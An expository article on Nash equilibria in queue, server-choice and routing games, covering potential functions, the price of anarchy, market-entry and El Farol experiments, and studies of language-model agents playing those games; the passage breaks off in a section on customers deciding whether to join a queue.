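# Nash equilibria in server-choice and routing games, and how they change with the arrival rate

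## The server-choice game and its equilibria

A server-choice game is a model in which people, vehicles or computer jobs each choose one of several places to get service, and the time each spends depends on how many others choose the same place. The server may be a clinic, a bank teller or a computer; in a routing game it is a road. The subject combines queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. *To Queue or Not to Queue*, Hassin and Haviv's standard survey of the field, traces the combination to a 1969 paper by P. Naor. Before Naor, researchers in applied queueing theory mostly recommended administrative measures for shortening queues and did not consider how customers would respond.

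### Two patients and two clinics

Two patients need treatment this morning, and each can go to clinic A or clinic B. Each clinic has one doctor, who needs an hour per patient. If both go to the same clinic, the doctor alternates between them and both leave after two hours. Neither patient knows where the other is going.

The patients are the players. A pure strategy is a definite choice, such as "go to A". A mixed strategy is a random choice with fixed probabilities, such as tossing a coin between A and B. The payoff is a delay, which each player wants to keep short. A patient is delayed one hour if alone at a server and two hours if another patient chooses the same one.

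A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If one patient goes to A and the other to B, each waits an hour, and a patient who switched would wait two, so this is an equilibrium. The same arrangement with the patients swapped is also an equilibrium. Both going to A is not, because either patient could halve their wait by switching to B.

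The game has a third equilibrium, in mixed strategies. Suppose the second patient goes to A with probability q. The first patient then expects a delay of (1 − q) × 1 + q × 2 = 1 + q hours at A and 2 − q hours at B. These are equal only when q = 1/2. If both patients choose by tossing a fair coin, each expects a delay of an hour and a half at either A or B, so neither can do better by changing strategy.

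The two delays must be equal in a mixed equilibrium. The expected delay of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the delays of the pure strategies in it, so if one of those had a longer delay than another, the player could lower the average by dropping it. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, stated this as a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibrium: every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must be a best response to what the others do. Players who mix are therefore indifferent between the options they use, and one finds nearly every mixed equilibrium by solving for that indifference.

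Under this condition, each patient's probabilities are, oddly, the ones that keep the other patient indifferent. Suppose the doctor at B is slower, so that a patient waits 1.5 hours there alone and 3 hours if the other patient is there too. Indifference now requires 1 + q = 3 − 1.5q, so each patient goes to the faster clinic with probability q = 0.8. An indifferent patient has no reason to prefer 0.8 to 0.7, so whether a mixed equilibrium would last depends on its stability.

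### Symmetric games with asymmetric equilibria

The game with two equal doctors is symmetric because exchanging the patients' names does not change the delays. An equilibrium is symmetric if all players use the same strategy. Here the coin-tossing equilibrium is symmetric and the other two are not. In a symmetric game, swapping the players' names in an equilibrium always gives an equilibrium, but not necessarily the same one.

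Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, and that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric one. The proof uses a rule that adjusts each player's strategy by shifting weight towards the pure strategies that do better than the player's current average. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves some set of strategies unchanged, and no player can gain by deviating from those strategies. In a symmetric game, players who start with the same strategy still share one after the adjustment, so the same argument restricted to symmetric strategies gives a symmetric equilibrium.

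A symmetric equilibrium may have to be mixed, as with the two patients. Cheng, Reeves and colleagues (2004) showed in *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* that an equilibrium in pure strategies also exists whenever the players have just two options. If everyone starts at B and players move to A one at a time for as long as the next mover gains, then nobody at B wants to go to A once the moves stop. Nobody at A wants to go back either, since the last mover strictly gained by coming. Rosenthal proved in 1973 that congestion games, in which players share resources that slow down with use, have a pure equilibrium with any number of options, provided all players add equally to the congestion.

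Games with more players have many more equilibria. *Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which n players choose between two identical roads. In one equilibrium, every player tosses a coin. In others, half the players always take one road and half always take the other. Equilibria can also mix the two kinds of behavior. With ten players, for example, nobody gains by changing if three always take the upper road, three always take the lower, and the other four toss coins.

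### The single-server queue

Real patients arrive at different times. The usual model treats both arrivals and service times as random. Arrivals form a Poisson process with arrival rate λ, the average number of customers who arrive per unit of time. In any short interval of length δ, the chance of an arrival is about λδ, regardless of what happened before. Service times are exponential with service rate μ, the average number of customers that a busy server finishes per unit of time. A service in progress ends within the next short interval of length δ with probability about μδ, however long it has already lasted.

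The Poisson assumption is reasonable for hospitals if the arrival rate can vary over the day. *Are Call Center and Hospital Arrivals Well Modeled by Nonhomogeneous Poisson Processes?* tested it on emergency department data. The first tests rejected it, but the data were consistent with it after corrections for rounded arrival times, for intervals over which the rate changed too much, and for pooling weeks with different arrival rates. The models here make the stronger assumption that the rate λ is constant.

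With one server, the mean time a customer spends in the system, waiting and service together, is

W = 1/(μ − λ).

Let ρ = λ/μ be the load. In the long run, the system moves from n customers to n + 1 as often as it moves back, so n + 1 customers are ρ times as likely as n. The probability of finding n customers is then (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number is ρ/(1 − ρ). A new arrival waits for the customers already present to be served and then for its own service, each taking 1/μ on average. Its average time in the system is therefore (1/μ) × (ρ/(1 − ρ) + 1) = 1/(μ − λ).

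For a clinic that can treat four patients an hour (μ = 4), the formula gives:

| Arrivals per hour (λ) | Load (λ/μ) | Mean number in the clinic | Mean time in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 20 minutes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 hour |
| 3.9 | 0.975 | 39 | 10 hours |

Raising the arrival rate from 1 to 2 patients an hour adds ten minutes to the average wait, while raising it from 3 to 3.9 adds nine hours. At λ = 4 or above, the queue grows without limit and the wait has no long-run average, although the server could keep up at λ = 4 if arrivals and services were perfectly regular.

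The formula applies in steady state, when the queue has run long enough that its starting point no longer matters. Hassin and Haviv give the example of a server with μ = 5 and four potential customers per unit of time, each of whom joins with probability 0.75. A customer deciding whether to join should expect to spend 1/(5 − 3) = 0.5 units of time in the system, though the first customer ever to arrive would expect less.

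### Fixed groups and steady streams

In the game with two patients, one patient's switch can double the other's delay. Any player in a small fixed group has to account for the effect of his or her own move, including the crowding it adds at the new server. In a steady stream of customers, one person more or less at a clinic barely changes the average delay, so each customer can take the delays as given.

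The equilibrium of such a stream is called a Wardrop equilibrium, after J. G. Wardrop, who formulated it for road traffic in 1952. *Wardrop Equilibria* (Correa and Stier-Moses, 2010) describes it as a state in which all the routes in use take equally long and no unused route would be quicker. This is the same indifference condition, applied to a crowd. Suppose two clinics, each with μ = 4, receive six arrivals an hour between them. If 3.3 an hour go to A and 2.7 to B, the mean times are 1.43 and 0.77 hours, so patients at A would do better at B. Only the even split, with a mean time of one hour at each clinic, gives no patient a reason to switch. When the servers are unequal, a slow one may go unused until the arrival rate reaches a breakpoint, the rate at which the set of servers in use changes.

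A Wardrop equilibrium determines how many customers go to each server, but not how each customer decides. For example, patients arrive at clinic A as a Poisson process with a rate of three an hour whether every patient tosses a coin or half of them always go to A.

Cominetti and colleagues proved that fixed groups approach this picture as they grow, and they distinguish two ways for a player to become small. In the first, n players share a fixed amount of traffic d, so each contributes d/n. If they choose between two identical roads by coin toss, the traffic on each road converges to d/2 as n increases. The asymmetric equilibria and the hybrids converge to the same even split, so it matters little which one the players reach. In the second, each player counts as one full vehicle but is on the road only with probability d/n. The average on each road is again d/2, but the number of vehicles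 stays random as n increases, and its distribution converges to a Poisson distribution. This model better describes customers who occasionally join a queue. Because the number of arrivals is random, a queue can form even where average arrivals are well below capacity.

### Queues that customers can and cannot see

The game also depends on what customers know when they choose. In an unobservable queue, they cannot see the length of the line and must rely on averages such as 1/(μ − λ). A strategy is then a single number, the probability of choosing A. In an observable queue, they see how many people are waiting, so a strategy must specify an action for every possible length. For example, a customer might join if fewer than five people are there and otherwise leave.

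Technology has changed which queues are observable. Hassin and Roet-Green (2016), in *The impact of inspection cost on equilibrium, revenue, and social-welfare*, cite hospitals that publish their emergency waiting times online, including 126 emergency rooms and urgent care centres in Ontario. Patients there can check the waiting time before they travel, but checking takes some effort, so the queue is observable only to those who check.

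### Avoiding and following the crowd

Clinics become less attractive, relative to the alternatives, as more people choose them, which Hassin and Haviv call avoiding the crowd. Some services become more attractive as more people use them, and customers then follow the crowd. The number of equilibria to expect depends largely on which of the two applies.

Symmetric equilibria can be found on a diagram whose horizontal axis shows p, the probability with which everyone else chooses A, and whose vertical axis shows the probability of choosing A that is best for one further customer. An equilibrium is a point where this best-response curve meets the diagonal, because choosing A with probability p is then a best response to everyone else doing the same.

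For two equal clinics, the curve runs along the top of the diagram while p is below 1/2, because a patient does best to choose A when the others favour B. At p = 1/2 the curve drops straight to the bottom. Since it never rises, it crosses the rising diagonal only once, so there is one symmetric equilibrium. A small fixed group may still have asymmetric equilibria, which the diagram does not show.

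For the opposite case, Hassin and Haviv use a shuttle that leaves as soon as it has seven passengers. The alternative is a bus with an average wait of five minutes. Commuters arrive at rate λ per minute and choose the shuttle with probability p, without seeing how many people are at its stop. A newcomer to the stop is equally likely to find anything from zero to six people there, so on average three more must arrive before the shuttle leaves. This takes 3/(λp) minutes, so the average wait falls as p rises.

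At λ = 1, the two waits are equal when p = 0.6. The bus is the better choice when p is below 0.6, and the shuttle is better when p is above it. The best-response curve therefore jumps from 0 to 1 at p = 0.6, and it meets the diagonal at the three equilibria, p = 0, p = 0.6 and p = 1. The middle equilibrium is at p = 3/(5λ), so it moves down as the arrival rate λ rises. When λ is below 0.6, the bus is always the better choice and p = 0 is the only equilibrium.

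The mixed equilibrium of the shuttle game is unstable. If slightly fewer than 60 per cent choose the shuttle, its wait rises above five minutes, and people switch to the bus. Each switch lengthens the shuttle's wait further, until everyone is on the bus. If slightly more than 60 per cent choose the shuttle, everyone ends up on it. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) describes the same outcome as a fundamental result for coordination games, in which the best reply is to copy the other player. The result is that, under a broad set of learning rules, populations leave the mixed equilibrium and settle on a pure one.

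At the clinics, the same kind of disturbance corrects itself. Biologists call an equilibrium strategy evolutionarily stable if, against any alternative that is an equally good reply to it, it does better than the alternative does against itself. Suppose some patients stop tossing a fair coin and instead choose A with probability z. If two of them meet in the game, they collide with probability z² + (1 − z)², which is more than 1/2 unless z = 1/2, so they expect more than an hour and a half. A coin tosser who meets one of them still expects exactly an hour and a half.

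Stability also depends on who plays against whom. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011) tested this in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, using a game that, like the two-clinic game, has two asymmetric pure equilibria and a symmetric mixed one. Students in eight groups of ten or twelve could change their choice at any moment during two-minute periods. When each student played against all the others, behaviour converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. When the experimenters split the students into two populations that played only against each other, without telling them, the populations moved towards opposite pure choices, even though this would pay one side 15 and the other 3. A common pool of patients choosing between the clinics corresponds to the single population, so the even mix should hold there.

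The one-crossing argument works only when a strategy is a single number. Hassin and Roet-Green had to prove uniqueness by other means because customers in their model can join, leave or pay to inspect the queue. A system also need not belong wholly to one type. In *On-Off Systems with Strategic Customers* (2025), where a server alternates between working and pausing, customers sometimes prefer a shorter queue and sometimes a longer one.

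### The price of anarchy

An equilibrium may not be good for the players as a group. The price of anarchy measures this loss as the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable by directing the players. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) introduced this measure as the "coordination ratio", and the journal version (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) called it the price of anarchy.

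Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's simplest example is in effect the game of the two patients. A dispatcher would send one patient to each clinic, for a total of two hours. If both patients choose by coin toss, the expected total is three hours, so the price of anarchy is 3/2. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the expected finishing time of the busier server instead of the total, which gives the same ratio here. They proved that, by their measure, the ratio for two equal servers never exceeds 3/2, however many players there are. With servers of different speeds, it can reach at least 1.618.

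The word "worst" matters in this definition because the patients would lose nothing if they could count on reaching one of the pure equilibria. Dividing a steady stream evenly between two identical queues also loses nothing, because it minimises the total delay. In the shuttle game at λ = 1, the average wait is five minutes if everyone takes the bus and three if everyone takes the shuttle, a ratio of 5/3. When everyone takes the bus, no commuter can shorten their wait by switching alone.

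## A fixed group choosing between two servers

When two patients choose between two clinics, checking all four outcomes is enough to find the pure equilibria. Ten patients have 1,024 possible outcomes, and checking them all would still not show whether an equilibrium exists for other groups and other delays. Rosenthal's 1973 argument covers all these cases.

### Rosenthal's potential function

In a congestion game, each player chooses one or more resources from a common set, and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. A driver's route may use several roads, and the driver's cost is the sum of the delays on those roads. In the clinic game, each patient uses one resource. Let a(n) be the delay at clinic A when n patients use it, and define b(n) likewise for clinic B.

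Rosenthal assigned a number to every arrangement of the players, which game theorists now call its potential. If x patients are at A and y are at B, the potential is

Φ = a(1) + a(2) + … + a(x) + b(1) + b(2) + … + b(y).

If the patients joined their clinics one at a time and each recorded the delay at the moment of joining, the potential would be the sum of those delays. It differs from the total delay because it leaves out the delay that later patients add for earlier ones.

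When one patient moves from A to B, the sum for A loses its last term, a(x), which was the patient's delay at A. The sum for B gains the term b(y + 1), which is the patient's delay at B. The change in the potential therefore equals the change in that patient's delay.

There are finitely many arrangements, so at least one has the lowest potential. No patient in that arrangement can shorten their delay by moving, because such a move would lower the potential further, which is impossible. The arrangement is therefore a pure equilibrium. The same argument works for drivers who use several roads, since the potential loses one term for each road a driver leaves and gains one for each road the driver joins.

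A group can reach an equilibrium if patients move one at a time, and only when the move shortens their own delay. Each move lowers the potential, so the group can never return to an earlier arrangement. The moves must therefore stop, and they can stop only at an equilibrium. If patients move simultaneously, the moves may never stop, because everyone at the crowded clinic may leave together and crowd the other one. The proof does not require delays to rise with use, so it also covers services that become quicker as more people choose them.

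### Two identical servers

If the clinics are equally fast and the delay rises with every extra patient, the pure equilibria are exactly the splits in which the numbers of patients at the two clinics differ by at most one. If A has at least two more patients than B, a patient who moves from A to B ends up in a smaller group, so the split is not an equilibrium. If the numbers differ by one or zero, a patient who moves makes the new clinic at least as crowded as the old one was, so nobody gains by moving.

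Gaspard and Leonard (2026), in *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems*, give this proof for two queues. They state the result for delays that never fall as a queue grows, but it needs delays that strictly rise. If the delay were an hour in both queues regardless of their length, every split would be an equilibrium.

Lariviere and Van Mieghem (2004), in *Strategically Seeking Service*, proved the same result for any number of identical options. Their customers choose among time slots at one facility, which is the same game with slots in place of servers. They also counted the equilibria, treating two arrangements as different if any customer makes a different choice. Ten patients choosing between two clinics have 252 equilibria, one for each way to divide 5–5. Eleven patients have 924, because either clinic can have six patients.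 With twenty customers and ten slots, the number is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵.

The number of equilibria matters because patients who choose independently cannot tell which one the others are aiming for. Lariviere and Van Mieghem showed that customers always reach a pure equilibrium if they choose in turn, see all earlier choices and know how many people are coming, as they could with an open appointment book. Without such a book, the only symmetric equilibrium is to choose every option with equal probability. Customers can follow that rule without knowing how many others there are or how quickly delays rise.

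### A faster and a slower server

The earlier example of a slower doctor at clinic B extends to larger groups if n patients each take n hours at A and 1.5n hours at B. With ten patients, the main possibilities are:

| Patients at A | Patients at B | Delay at A (hours) | Delay at B (hours) | Potential | Total delay (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | – | 55 | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 40.5 | 70 |
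| 7 | 3 | 7 | 4.5 | 37 | 62.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 60 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 41.5 | 70 |

When seven patients are at A, one of them can move to B and wait six hours instead of seven, which lowers the potential by the same one hour, from 37 to 36. When five are at A, a patient at B can move to A and wait six hours instead of 7.5, which lowers the potential by 1.5. With six at A and four at B, everyone waits six hours. A patient who moved to B would wait 7.5 hours and one who moved to A would wait seven, so nobody moves. Every pure equilibrium is therefore a 6–4 split, and there are 210 of them, one for each way of choosing the four patients who go to B. This split also has the lowest possible total delay.

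For the symmetric mixed equilibrium, let each of N patients choose A with probability p. A patient who goes to A expects to find (N − 1)p others there, and one who goes to B expects (N − 1)(1 − p). The two expected delays are equal when

1 + (N − 1)p = 1.5 × [1 + (N − 1)(1 − p)],

which gives

p = 0.6 + 0.2/(N − 1).

For ten patients p is about 0.622, and each patient expects to wait 6.6 hours. The second term arises because a patient's own treatment adds an hour to the delay at A but an hour and a half at B, which favours A by half an hour. To cancel that advantage, the other patients must choose A slightly more than 60 per cent of the time. The second term shrinks as the group grows, because one patient's own treatment matters less.

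| Patients (N) | Pure equilibrium (A–B) | Mean delay there (hours) | Probability of A in the symmetric equilibrium | Mean delay there (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 6–4 | 6 | 0.622 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 60–40 | 60 | 0.602 | 60.6 |

A patient alone always goes to A. The slower clinic, B, is first used when there is a second patient, so N = 2 is a breakpoint. In the pure equilibrium for two patients, one waits an hour at A and the other waits an hour and a half at B. The patient at B does not move to A because the wait there would then be two hours. With ten patients, six go to A and four to B, which happens to make the delays exactly equal.

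As N grows, the probability of choosing A in the mixed equilibrium approaches 0.6, the share of patients who choose A in the pure equilibria. The number of pure equilibria, counted by which patients choose A, keeps rising. With 100 patients there are more than 10²⁸, but each sends 60 patients to A. *Generic Uniqueness of Equilibrium in Large Crowding Games* contains a general theorem of this kind. Finite games often have many equilibria, but adding copies of every player almost always makes them converge to a single one.

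### The cost of failing to coordinate

The extra 0.6 hours in the mixed equilibrium come almost entirely from random variation in how many patients go to A. If n of the ten patients go to A, the total delay is 60 + 2.5(n − 6)² hours, which is lowest when n is six. When patients choose independently with p = 0.622, exactly six go to A on only about a quarter of mornings. The number at A has a standard deviation of about 1.5, and the total delay averages 66 hours instead of 60.

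With 100 patients, each patient's average delay is still 0.6 hours longer in the mixed equilibrium than in a pure one. But the typical delay is now 60 hours, so this loss has fallen from 10 per cent of the delay to 1 per cent. The percentage falls because the random variation in the number at A grows more slowly than the number itself.

Lariviere and Van Mieghem mistakenly remark that customers whose delay costs rise linearly would be indifferent between randomising and a pure equilibrium, and so would have no reason to pay for an appointment system. Suppose ten customers choose between two identical servers, and each of the n users at a server is delayed n hours. Each customer is delayed five hours if they split evenly, but 5.5 hours on average if they choose by tossing coins. Another theorem in their paper explains the difference. When the total delay at a server rises by more with each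 added user, as it does here, only the pure equilibria minimise the total delay across both servers.

### Choosing between two roads in the laboratory

In theory, a group has many pure equilibria that are hard to find and one mixed equilibrium that wastes time. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) tested which of these equilibria people come closest to. In each of 12 sessions, 18 students, mostly from the University of Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. The travel time was 6 + 2n on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of students on that road. Students earned more when they spent less time travelling.

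In every pure equilibrium, 12 players take the main road and six take the side road, and each trip takes 30 units of time. There are 18,564 such equilibria. An 11–7 split would reduce the total travel time from 540 units to 539, but a player on the side road could then gain by switching. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player takes the main road with probability 58/85, about 0.682.

In six sessions the players learned only their own travel time after each round. In the other six they also learned the time on the road they had not taken.

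| Per round | Same pure equilibrium every time | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Observed, own time shown | Observed, both times shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number on the side road | 6 | 5.72 | 5.98 | 6.06 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 0 | 1.98 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| Players who changed road | 0 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 4.3 |

The averages fit the pure equilibrium very closely, but no group settled into one, and the number of drivers on each road kept fluctuating until the last round. Selten and colleagues also rejected the mixed equilibrium. Their strongest evidence is that players who randomised afresh each round would have changed roads 72 per cent more often than the students did. The observed averages also differ from the mixed equilibrium's prediction. The difference is statistically clear, because no session's average was below 5.85, but it is less than a third of one driver.

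The students therefore had tendencies but not fixed habits. On average, a student switched roads in about a quarter of the rounds, and only four of the 216 never switched. Those who switched more often tended to earn less. Selten and colleagues classified 44 per cent of the students as direct responders, who tended to leave a road after a bad result. Another 14 per cent tended to leave after a good result, perhaps because they expected it to attract others to that road. The remaining 42 per cent showed no strong pattern.

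Seeing both travel times reduced the fluctuations only slightly. Selten and colleagues suggest that players who saw only their own time sometimes changed road to check the travel time on the other. They also simulated players who become more likely to repeat choices that have paid well. The simulation matched the range of the human data on six measures, but this is weak support for the model, because they tried 12,100 combinations of starting values and only one fitted.

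### Market-entry experiments

Economists have run many more experiments on the market-entry game, which is similar to the two-server game. Each of N players enters a market or stays out. *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games* (Duffy and Hopkins, 2004) describes a simple version in which staying out pays a fixed amount v. Entering pays v + r(c − m), where m is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity and r is the amount by which each extra entrant lowers the other entrants' payoffs. Staying out is like choosing a server whose delay doesn't depend on how many people use it.

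A player does better by entering than by staying out only if the number of entrants, including that player, is below c. If c is not a whole number, the number of entrants in a pure equilibrium is the largest whole number below c. If c is a whole number, either c or c − 1 players enter. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability p, and a player who enters must expect c entrants in total, so 1 + (N − 1)p = c and p = (c − 1)/(N − 1).

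Amnon Rapoport and several co-authors tested games of this type in the 1990s. In *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players* (1995), Sundali, Rapoport and Seale told a group of 20 people the limit before each decision. The number of entrants quickly came close to the limit, although the players differed considerably in how they decided. Rapoport's group later ran 100 rounds with a changing limit, reported in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games* (1998). Total entry again fitted the Nash equilibrium very well, and the differences between individuals did not shrink with practice.

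Erev and Rapoport (1998), in *Coordination, “Magic,” and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, found that 12 players converged quickly even when they knew little about the game. Each session lasted 20 rounds with a constant limit. Players switched less often between entering and staying out as the rounds went on, which suggests that they were forming habits.

The experiment closest to a choice between servers is in Rapoport, Seale and Winter's *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games* (2000). Each player could enter one of two markets or neither, and both markets' limits varied from round to round. Total entry was again well coordinated, whether the markets were equal or unequal. The same researchers reported in *Coordination and learning behavior in large groups with asymmetric players* (2002) that the equilibrium also explained total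 entry when players had different incentives, but explained individual behavior less well.

This success depends on the payoffs. In *Tacit Coordination in a Decentralized Market Entry Game with Fixed Capacity*, people in groups of six chose whether to pay a fee to enter a market that could support only a fixed number of firms. The results varied with that number, the fee and whether the groups stayed together, and even total entry did not converge to equilibrium.

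We also cannot infer how individuals behave from a good fit in total entry. Duffy and Hopkins concluded from the earlier experiments that some people appeared to mix and others to stick to one choice, which matches neither the symmetric mixed equilibrium nor a pure one.

Duffy and Hopkins argued that the experiments had been too short. If one player happens to enter slightly more often than the rest, the others earn slightly less from entering, so they enter less often, which makes entry more attractive to the first player. Small differences grow until some players always enter and the rest always stay out. Duffy and Hopkins proved that two standard models of learning lead to such a pure equilibrium, or very close to one, in the long run. This is compatible with a stable mix in a large population, because the share of people at each server can stay constant while each person settles on one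 server.

To test the prediction, Duffy and Hopkins had nine groups of six students play 100 rounds of an unchanging game with a limit of 2.1. Two players enter in a pure equilibrium, earning $8.20 each, while the other four earn $8.00. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium each player enters with probability 0.22, for an average of 1.32 entrants. The groups differed in what they saw after each round:

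| What players saw | Mean entrants in the last 50 rounds, by group | Groups in a pure equilibrium throughout the last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoff | 1.54, 1.86, 2.08 | 0 of 3 |
| The payoff rule and the total number of entrants | 2.04, 2.32, 2.40 | 0 of 3 |
| The payoff rule and each player's choice | 2.00, 2.06, 2.22 | 2 of 3 |

Of the three groups that could see individual choices, one stayed in a single pure equilibrium for the last 46 rounds and another did so for the last 15. The third reached a pure equilibrium but left it after seven rounds. Neither learning model predicted that this information would matter, since a player's payoff depends only on how many others enter. A plausible explanation is that people stop trying to enter when they can see that the same two players always do.

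Three groups per condition is a small sample, and the players had little to gain from sorting because the two choices differed by only 20 cents in equilibrium. Still, the result may help explain why Selten's drivers never settled down. They had three times as many players to coordinate with and never saw who took which road.

### The El Farol problem and the minority game

Experiments with AI agents have mostly used a different version of the entry decision, the El Farol bar game, which W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994 and named after a bar in Santa Fe. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026) describe the rules in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*. Each week, N people independently decide whether to go to the bar. Going is enjoyable if at most L people come and unpleasant if more do, while staying at home has a payoff of zero. People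 know only past attendance.

In every pure equilibrium, exactly L people go. Arthur was interested in how people could predict attendance at all. If everyone uses the same method and it predicts an empty bar, everyone goes and the prediction fails. Arthur's simulated customers each kept several rules of thumb, such as predicting the same attendance as last week, and used whichever had recently been most accurate. Attendance averaged close to L but fluctuated widely from week to week, much like the traffic on Selten's side road.

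In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game, in which an odd number of players choose between two sides and those on the less popular side win. Splitting the players as evenly as possible is a pure equilibrium, as it is in the game with two identical servers. In a 6–5 split, a player who leaves the majority makes the other side the majority, and so still loses.

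Someone always loses in these games, so a group that plays repeatedly might prefer to take turns. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that learned by trial and error while competing for a single prize. The agents often scored above 0.9 on conventional measures of fairness, but on every measure of turn-taking they did worse than agents choosing at random.

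### Language models at the bar

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had groups of three or four language-model agents play the El Farol game for 30 to 100 rounds. They made 43 runs with attendance limits of one or two. The smaller models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the larger ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All are older than the leading models of late 2026. Each agent received a prompt with the rules, the number of players, the limit, recent attendance and an instruction to maximise its own payoff. The agents could not communicate.

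With four agents and a limit of two, groups of larger models exceeded the limit in 72.5 per cent of rounds and groups of smaller models in 53.8 per cent. If four players each tossed a coin, they would exceed it in 31.25 per cent of rounds. Mori and Johnson conclude that the agents often perform worse than chance and that more capable models make overload more likely.

However, tossing a coin is not an equilibrium of this game. Mori and Johnson gave an agent +1 for going when the bar was within its limit, +1 for staying away when it was over the limit, and −1 otherwise. If the other three toss coins, an agent that goes wins half the time, while one that stays away wins only when all the others go, one time in eight. An agent that follows its instructions should therefore go more often. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 0.65, and the group exceeds the limit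 in about 57 per cent of rounds. There is also a pure equilibrium in which three agents always go and the fourth never does, so the bar is always over its limit. If one of the three stayed away, attendance would fall to two, which is within the limit, and that agent would still lose.

The smaller models' overload rate is close to what the symmetric equilibrium would produce, and the larger models' rate is above it. Much of the overload therefore comes from the payoffs and would occur even among perfectly rational players, though the similar rates do not show that the smaller models were playing the equilibrium.

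The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the prompts and the randomisation method may have differed between the two sets of runs, and they give no margins of error. Their figures are also hard to reconcile. They put 19 of 20 agents from the four-player, large-model runs in a category whose members contributed to an overload in an average of only 21 per cent of rounds. If a group of four exceeds a limit of two in 72.5 per cent of rounds, its members must average at least 54 per cent, so the two figures can hardly come from the same runs.

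The prompts had a clearer effect. In runs with three agents and a limit of one, Mori and Johnson gave all the agents in a group the same short description of a personality:

| Personality in the prompt | Rounds over the limit |
|---|---|
| Cautious, avoids crowds | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Expects recent patterns to continue | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

This version is a three-player minority game. In its symmetric equilibrium, each player chooses either server with equal probability, which gives 50 per cent. A sentence or two in the prompt moved the agents far above or below that figure. All these groups used the larger models.

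Many agents did settle into habits. Mori and Johnson sorted all 154 agents by their behaviour into three clusters, which they call tribes. Almost half went to the bar in about 85 per cent of rounds, and a quarter went in only about 20 per cent. But the agents neither communicated nor knew who the others were, and the clusters partly reflect the prompts they were given: 73 per cent of the agents with the optimistic prompt were in the cluster that went most often. In some runs the program also reversed 15 per cent of the agents' decisions at random, so an agent that always chose to go would have appeared to go 85 per cent of the time.

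### Language models sharing a network

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, found different behaviour in agents running on Google's Gemini Pro. Each agent bids for a share of a network's capacity, pays its bid, and receives capacity in proportion to it. The agents choose how much to bid instead of which server to use, but a higher bid by one still reduces the others' shares.

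In the version with two agents, the whole capacity is worth 2 to each. In the Nash equilibrium both bid 0.5, so each receives half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps 0.5 after paying. If both bid 0.1, each still receives half but keeps 0.9. This is not an equilibrium in a single round, because an agent whose opponent bids 0.1 can earn about 1.21 by bidding 0.35.

When Yao and colleagues told the agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, the agents' bids converged to the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then told them that the game would last ten rounds, that they should maximise their total payoff, and that everyone would profit if all bids fell together. In the same prompt, they set the goal, "Establish a low-bid cooperation state to save money," and advised the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. The two agents lowered their bids and came close to the best joint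 outcome.

This shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but the strategy came largely from the prompt. When Yao and colleagues gave agents a long horizon without the advice, the agents changed their actions only slowly, and the result depended on where they started. When the prompt did not mention the number of rounds, play was unstable and varied greatly between models.

In a related game where two firms choose how much to produce, the agents cut their output from 5 units each to 3.75, the best level for the two together, by the fifth round. In the last round, with no future cooperation to protect, one agent returned to the output that was best for itself.

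In groups of more than two, agents that saw every individual action learned to cooperate, while agents that saw only the total behaved erratically, even though an agent needs only the total to calculate its own payoff. Duffy and Hopkins's students had likewise settled into an equilibrium only when they could see each other's individual choices.

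## A steady stream of arrivals choosing among unequal servers

In the market-entry games, a fixed group of players chose between entering a market and staying out. Patients deciding whether to visit a busy clinic face a similar choice, but they arrive in a steady stream, and how long they wait if they enter depends on the arrival rate. *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes* (Hilderbrand and Edelson, 1975) analysed this game for customers who cannot see the queue before they decide.

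### Joining or staying away

Suppose treatment is worth R to each patient, minus C for each unit of time spent in the clinic. If all λ patients join, each spends 1/(μ − λ) in the clinic on average and gains R − C/(μ − λ). This gain is positive when λ is below μ − C/R, so everyone joins up to that rate.

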